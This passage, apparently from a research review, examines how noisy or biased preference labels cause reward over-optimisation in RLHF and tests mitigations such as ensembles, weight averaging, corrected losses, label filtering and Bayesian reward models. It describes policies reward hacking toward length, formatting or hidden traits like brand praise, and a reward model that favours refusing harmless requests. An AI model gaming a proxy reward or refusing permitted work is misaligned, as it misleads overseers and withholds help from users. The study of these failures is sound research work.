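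Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators tend to rate prompts as less harmful. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. This link may be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether leaving them out improves a reward model.

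### Random error, differing values and shared bias

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that hides a label's true value, for example when an annotator loses focus or misreads a guideline. It treats disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experience as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

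In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotator error alone could produce rates this high, since four annotators who each err on 15% of pairs would split on 48% of them. But the team judged that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

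Three of the researchers assigned these causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can easily find such a difference and attribute the disagreement to it. Stronger evidence of pluralism is that annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators who were unsure about a close call would more often report slight preferences.

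Standard reward models don't preserve disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that the models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, so the preferences lost may come disproportionately from those groups.

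Shared bias is less visible in the data than random error, because people who share a bias agree. *ABC-Align* (2026) compares the two in a simulation where the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. Simulated annotators compare responses using the true weights plus random noise that averages zero, while a biased teacher uses weights tilted in one direction. With enough comparisons, a reward model should recover the true relative weights from the noisy annotators, but more comparisons from the teacher bring it closer to the tilted weights.

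### Errors that more data would not remove

Random guesses on close pairs are the least worrying departure from uniform flips. They don't affect the labels on clear pairs, and their errors cancel out as labels accumulate, unlike the errors in Wu's test, which reversed every close pair.

A bias that annotators share doesn't cancel out, but it doesn't necessarily make the true reward peak and then fall. In the simulation with 20 features, if the features are normally distributed and the bias is modest, the true reward keeps rising with the biased reward, only more slowly. It peaks when a feature stops being useful but annotators keep rewarding it.

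Annotators may share a bias towards longer responses. Suppose that adding x hundred words to a response changes its true quality by x − x²/4, which peaks at 200 extra words and returns to zero at 400. If the bias adds another x to the reward that annotators act on, the learned reward peaks at 400 extra words. A policy that maximises this reward would add 400 words and end up with the same true quality as it started with. Collecting ten times as many labels would only locate the 400-word peak more precisely. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels would move neither peak, given enough direct comparisons.

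Some annotator biases cancel if the platform is well designed. For example, a habit of picking the left-hand response averages out when positions are random, as they were in Wu's study. Shuffling the pair doesn't cancel a preference for longer responses, because length is a property of the response itself, and a policy can easily write longer responses.

If annotators make more errors when judging some qualities than others, a reward model can learn a bias that no annotator holds. Suppose correctness is worth a reward margin of 2 and neat formatting a margin of 1, and that annotators mislabel 40% of the pairs that differ only in correctness but 10% of those that differ only in formatting. With unlimited data, the fitted margins are 0.31 for correctness and 0.78 for formatting. A reward model that adds these margins will rank a neat wrong answer above a plain correct one. Direct comparisons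 between those two kinds of answer would counteract this bias, but annotators might find them hard to judge too.

Lasting differences in values are harder to classify. If 60% of people prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, the reward margin settles at 0.41 in favour of long. With a KL penalty of 0.1, a policy that began with an even split would write long answers 98% of the time. The share of people who get the length they prefer rises from 50% to almost 60% and never falls, so by that measure there is no over-optimisation, although the minority is worse off. But if the annotators aren't typical of the users, and only 40% of users prefer long answers, the share of users who get the length they prefer falls towards 40% from the first step while the proxy reward climbs.

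Experiments with random flips therefore represent lapses of attention and randomised response fairly well. They probably overstate the harm from pairs that annotators find nearly equal. They also omit shared tastes and uneven error rates, which are the errors most likely to create a turning point in true reward in a deployed system, because they would do so even with unlimited data.

A gold reward model trained on labels from people who overrate length would also overrate it, so its scores would not reveal this error. Users who don't share that preference could find the responses getting worse well before the gold score peaks, even if no labels were flipped.

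## Corrections and safeguards tested on noisy preferences

Researchers have proposed several ways to make reward models less vulnerable to wrong labels. If one of these methods improves a policy trained on noisy preferences, that alone does not show that the noise caused the over-optimisation, because the method may help just as much when the labels are clean. Researchers therefore need to compare the method's gains with and without added noise.

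### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine them:

- the mean of the scores;
- the worst case, which is the lowest score;
- a variance-penalised score, which is the mean − λ × the variance of the scores.

Suppose five models all give one response a score of 3, while another response gets 2 from four of them and 8 from the fifth. The second response has the higher mean (3.2 against 3) because of one model's mistake. The first has the higher worst-case score (3 against 2) and the higher variance-penalised score at λ = 0.5 (3 against 0.3). But if all five models gave the second response an 8, it would score higher under every method.

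The five models are likely to share mistakes because they all learned from the same labels, including the flipped ones. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, averaging removes 40% of the error variance, compared with 80% if the errors were independent.

In best-of-n with clean labels, none of the ensembles over-optimised up to 8.4 nats. With 25% of labels flipped, the ensemble mean over-optimised, but the worst-case and variance-penalised scores did not. These two conservative scores therefore either moved the peak beyond the range tested or removed it.

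The worst case and the variance penalty had only a small advantage over the mean. At n = 12,500 with flipped labels, the mean beat single reward models in 57.8% of comparisons, compared with 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Averaging raised the curve, which accounts for nearly all of the gain at the end.

The larger percentage gain of ensembles over single models with flipped labels (up to 75%, against about 30% with clean ones) may reflect a lower baseline, so it doesn't establish that ensembles mainly repair damage from noise. For example, if a single model gained 0.80 with clean labels and 0.32 with noisy ones (made-up values), an improvement of 0.24 in both cases would be 30% of the first and 75% of the second. The win rates suggest something like this happened. The variance-penalised ensemble beat single models 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2%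 with flipped ones, a difference about the size of the standard deviation across the single models.

Averaging helped less with PPO. With the smallest reward models and 25% flips, the mean won only 50.8% of comparisons with single models, while the variance penalty won 59.0%. Neither conservative score eliminated over-optimisation without a KL penalty, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 did so without notably reducing gold reward. Single models had needed a KL penalty of 0.2.

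The mean ensemble reached its best final gold reward with a penalty of 0.01 when labels were clean, and with a penalty of 0.1 when 25% of labels were flipped. Flipping labels shrinks the rewards, so the best penalty should have fallen if gold reward still peaked at the same KL. The increase therefore suggests that gold reward peaks at a lower KL when labels are noisy. This evidence is weak, because the best penalty for single models did not change.

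The team also extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with flipped labels and a penalty of 0.01, and gold reward stayed stable. This is limited reassurance, because a penalised policy hardly moves once it has settled, so the extra steps may have added little optimisation.

The variance penalty's weight λ may need retuning when labels are noisy. If label flips halve every score, the mean halves but the variance falls to a quarter, so λ must double to have the same effect on the ranking. Worst-case optimisation needs no such adjustment. In the experiments, however, the results were not sensitive to λ. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and both were noticeably better than ensembles of three.

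### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. Ramé and colleagues' *WARM* (2024) instead averages the models' weights, so only one model has to run.

For a reward model that is linear in its weights, averaging the weights gives exactly the same scores as the mean ensemble. In a deeper network, it can suppress errors that only some of the models learned. Suppose one model in five memorises a wrong label through a feature that depends on two layers, and the weights involved are zero in the other four models. Averaging the scores leaves a fifth of the error, while averaging the weights divides each layer's contribution by five and leaves a twenty-fifth. Weight averaging preserves the full strength of a sign of quality that all five models learned in the same way.

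Weight averaging does not weaken an error that all five models learned, and flipped preference labels in a shared dataset can produce such errors. It should raise true reward where the models' errors differ. But averaging produces a single model, which leaves no disagreement between models to penalise, so it cannot reproduce the conservative scores that prevented the decline in true reward under best-of-n sampling.

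### What corrected and smoothed losses do to a label

The corrected loss for a known flip rate p can be rewritten in a simpler form. Ordinary training pulls the model's predicted probability towards 1 when a label favours a response and towards 0 when it doesn't. If y is that target, the corrected loss replaces it with

(y − p) / (1 − 2p).

Label smoothing also changes the target, but in the opposite direction. The table compares the two for a response that wins 90% of comparisons when the labels are clean, and therefore 70% when 25% of the labels are flipped.

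| Loss | Target if the label favours the response | Target if it doesn't | Average target | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Corrected, p = 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The correction recovers the clean margin, while smoothing shrinks the noisy margin further. However, the correction also increases the variance of each gradient. At p = 0.25, its targets are twice as far apart as ordinary ones, so the variance is four times as large. At p = 0.4, the variance is 25 times as large.

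For close pairs, the correction multiplies a margin and its error by the same factor, so it does not make the order of responses more reliable. The correction therefore does not improve best-of-n when labellers compare all pairs equally often. When they compare some pairs more often than others, it can fix rankings that flips distorted, as in the earlier example with four summaries. In PPO, the correction mainly undoes the shift that flips cause on the β axis, while smoothing increases that shift.

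The corrected loss also has a problem when each pair has only one label. No predicted probability can reach a target of 1.5, so the margin keeps growing throughout training, even if the label is wrong. A reward model large enough to memorise its training pairs could become extremely confident in flipped labels.

Forward correction avoids this by applying the flips to the model's prediction instead of the label. If labels are flipped with probability p and the model gives a response a probability P of winning, training fits p + (1 − 2p)P to the noisy labels. This is the maximum-likelihood approach that Weng and colleagues analysed. Its gradient almost vanishes when a label contradicts a confident prediction. At p = 0.25, a label that contradicts a margin of 4 has a gradient of 0.03, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary loss. Training in effect treats such a label as flipped. That helps if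 the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the few labels that could correct it have little effect.

### Discarding or reversing suspect labels

Some methods go further and remove or reverse labels that a model rates as implausible, which can turn close preferences into clear ones. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response, which corresponds to a true margin of 0.41. After 25% of labels are flipped, 55 of 100 favour that response. Discarding 25 of the 45 opposing labels leaves a majority of 55 to 20 and a fitted margin of 1.01. Reversing those 25 labels instead gives 80 to 20 and a margin of 1.39. PPO would optimise harder against either of these reward models than against one trained on clean labels, so over-optimisation could begin sooner at the same β.

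Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost, to decide which labels to leave out. Their method works in four steps:

1. A frozen language model turns each response into a vector.
2. For every two responses i and j, the cost of a match is the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss between the label of i and the model's prediction for j.
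3. The program finds the cheapest matching that covers only a fraction κ of the data.
4. The reward model trains on the matched labels and ignores the rest.

A label that contradicts the predictions for similar responses is hard to match, so such labels tend to drop out. The best κ was close to 1 minus the noise rate.

The team flipped labels in the training data of three datasets and left the test data unchanged. The labels are ratings of single responses, sorted into high and low, rather than preferences between two responses. The table shows how much of the variation in the test data the reward models explained.

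| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| Forward correction | 11.6% | 40.9% | 66.8% |
| Optimal transport | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

Much of the improvement came from leaving out labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a version that matched all the data reached 71.0%, while one that left out labels but ignored the similarity between responses reached 75.1%.

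Forward correction did little by comparison, but this is weak evidence against using it on private labels. Pan and colleagues built their method for errors that depend on the response. A single flip rate describes such errors badly, but it fits randomised response, which flips every label with the same known probability. All the methods compared also used vectors from an existing reward model already trained on other preference data, so they might compare differently in a reward model trained from scratch.

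Pan and colleagues then trained two policies against each reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to score the safety of the policies' responses. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, optimal transport raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 0.217 to 0.268 on a second benchmark, FFT. With LLaMA2-7B, the gains were 0.012 and 0.036, respectively.

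The team attributes the lower scores under ordinary training to reward hacking. But each policy was scored only once, at the end of training, so the results don't show whether a better reward model raised scores at every level of optimisation, delayed the peak or slowed the decline. The comparison also lacks a policy trained against a reward model with clean labels, which would have shown how much of the shortfall was due to noise.

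### A Bayesian reward model with and without flips

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the structure of the reward model. Their model describes each response with 1,024 non-negative features, most of them close to zero. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with non-negative weights. Training treats the features and weights as uncertain quantities and penalises departures from a prior that favours small values. The aim is for a few meaningful features to determine the reward while misleading ones, such as length, lose their influence.

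They trained this Bayesian model and an ordinary one on preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public datasets, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. The next table gives the Bayesian model's accuracy gain over the ordinary one, in percentage points. The last two columns come from RewardBench, whose pairs differ from the training data.

| Base model and training pairs | Unified-Feedback, no flips | Unified-Feedback, 25% flips | RewardBench, no flips | RewardBench, 25% flips |
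|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 40,000 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2B, 400,000 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 400,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

On Unified-Feedback, flipping a quarter of the labels changed the Bayesian model's accuracy gain over the ordinary model by less than one point. On RewardBench, the gain grew for one base model and shrank for the other. The method makes reward models more accurate in general, but there is little evidence that it specifically repairs damage from flipped labels. Part of the gain may come from the learning rate rather than the new structure, since the Bayesian model's learning rate was five times the ordinary model's.

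The same experiments tested label smoothing, with mixed results. With 25% of labels flipped and 40,000 pairs, it raised RewardBench accuracy by 4.7 points for Gemma-2B and 7.2 for Gemma-2-2B. With 400,000 pairs, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 points for Gemma-2B and raised it by 2.0 for Gemma-2-2B. On Unified-Feedback, it made Gemma-2B slightly worse at both dataset sizes. Smoothing limits how confident a model can become, which probably matters more when data are scarce.

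Duan and colleagues also ran best-of-n up to n = 405, or 5 nats, with reward models trained on the ordinary data without added flips. They report that the ordinary model showed reward hacking as n grew, while the Bayesian one stayed consistent with the gold reward. This suggests a later peak or a gentler decline for the Bayesian model, but the experiment did not test whether that holds under added noise. The gold model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share the proxies' biases.

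Two experts compared responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after PPO against a larger Bayesian reward model. They preferred the trained policy's responses in 51% of comparisons and the original model's in 31%. This shows that the training helped, but showing that it reduced over-optimisation would require a comparison with a policy trained against an ordinary reward model.

The new structure reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.488 to 0.123 on pairs where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. This could be useful because noise can strengthen a reward model's reliance on length. But accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still preferred the worse response most of the time.

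This reward model's weights cannot be negative, so it also has no feature that lowers a score. One of its more heavily weighted features was most active on a reply that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. A policy could therefore raise its reward by refusing harmless requests, unless other features added at least as much to the score of a reply that answered them.

### Using these methods on private data

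None of these methods needs the original labels. A developer who receives labels privatised by randomised response can train an ensemble on them, correct them or discard some without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Choosing λ, κ or the strength of a prior usually requires clean test labels, but randomised labels can also be used. Test accuracy on them equals p + (1 − 2p) × true accuracy, so the same setting still scores highest. At p = 0.25, true accuracies of 70% and 72% appear as 60% and 61%, so telling them apart takes more labels. Accuracy remains a poor guide to the turning point, so a developer would still want to measure that point directly, for example with HedgeTune.

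An ensemble is harder to justify with DP-SGD. Five training runs use more of the privacy budget than one, so keeping the same overall guarantee requires about √5 times as much noise in each. Averaging the five models divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √5, so the mean is about as noisy as a single private model.

The conservative scores could still help in this case. Each run has its own gradient noise, so the models would disagree most about the responses that privacy noise affects most, and the worst-case score would penalise those responses.

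Optimal-transport filtering does not combine well with DP-SGD. Whether the filter keeps an example depends on the others in the batch, so changing one record can alter the gradients of several examples. Clipping each example's gradient does not limit that effect, so the usual privacy calculation would no longer apply.

### When the labels are right and the reward is still wrong

All of these methods look for conflicts between labels or between models. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies a case with hardly any such conflict.

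Qwen2.5-7B was trained to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you": good ones that mention AI, and poor ones that don't. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, a response that mentioned AI beat one that didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of people gave similar results, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

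These labels are correct because the preferred responses were better. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs with similar content, it favoured the response without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But the training pairs didn't separate quality from the keyword, and the reward model learned to reward both. On its own set of matched pairs, it scored the response that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling then raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 20% to 60%, and PPO raised it to nearly 100%.

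A corrected loss would change little here, because the flip rate is close to zero. The members of an ensemble would all learn the same association and agree about it. Filtering could make matters worse. Among pairs where only one response mentioned AI, 99.7% of labels favoured that response. A filter would be most likely to discard the remaining 0.3%, which are the best evidence in the data that the keyword is not what people want.

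Hahm and colleagues report that three kinds of specialised reward model, including weight averaging, failed to solve the problem without making the responses worse. Best-of-n made the keyword more common even with reward models from outside the experiment that had no preference for it. The policy's best answers happened to contain the keyword, so selecting for quality also selected for it.

Measured quality rose throughout, so a gold reward that did not depend on the keyword would show no turning point. The team found the same amplification when the hidden trait was praise for a brand or a claim that one sex is superior. Users who object to such content would see the responses getting worse while the gold reward was still rising.

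The amplification stopped when Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer similar in quality. This suggests that a developer who suspects a particular bias could collect comparisons between equally good responses that differ only in the feature that bias favours. These comparisons would add information that the original labels lacked, whether or not any had been flipped.
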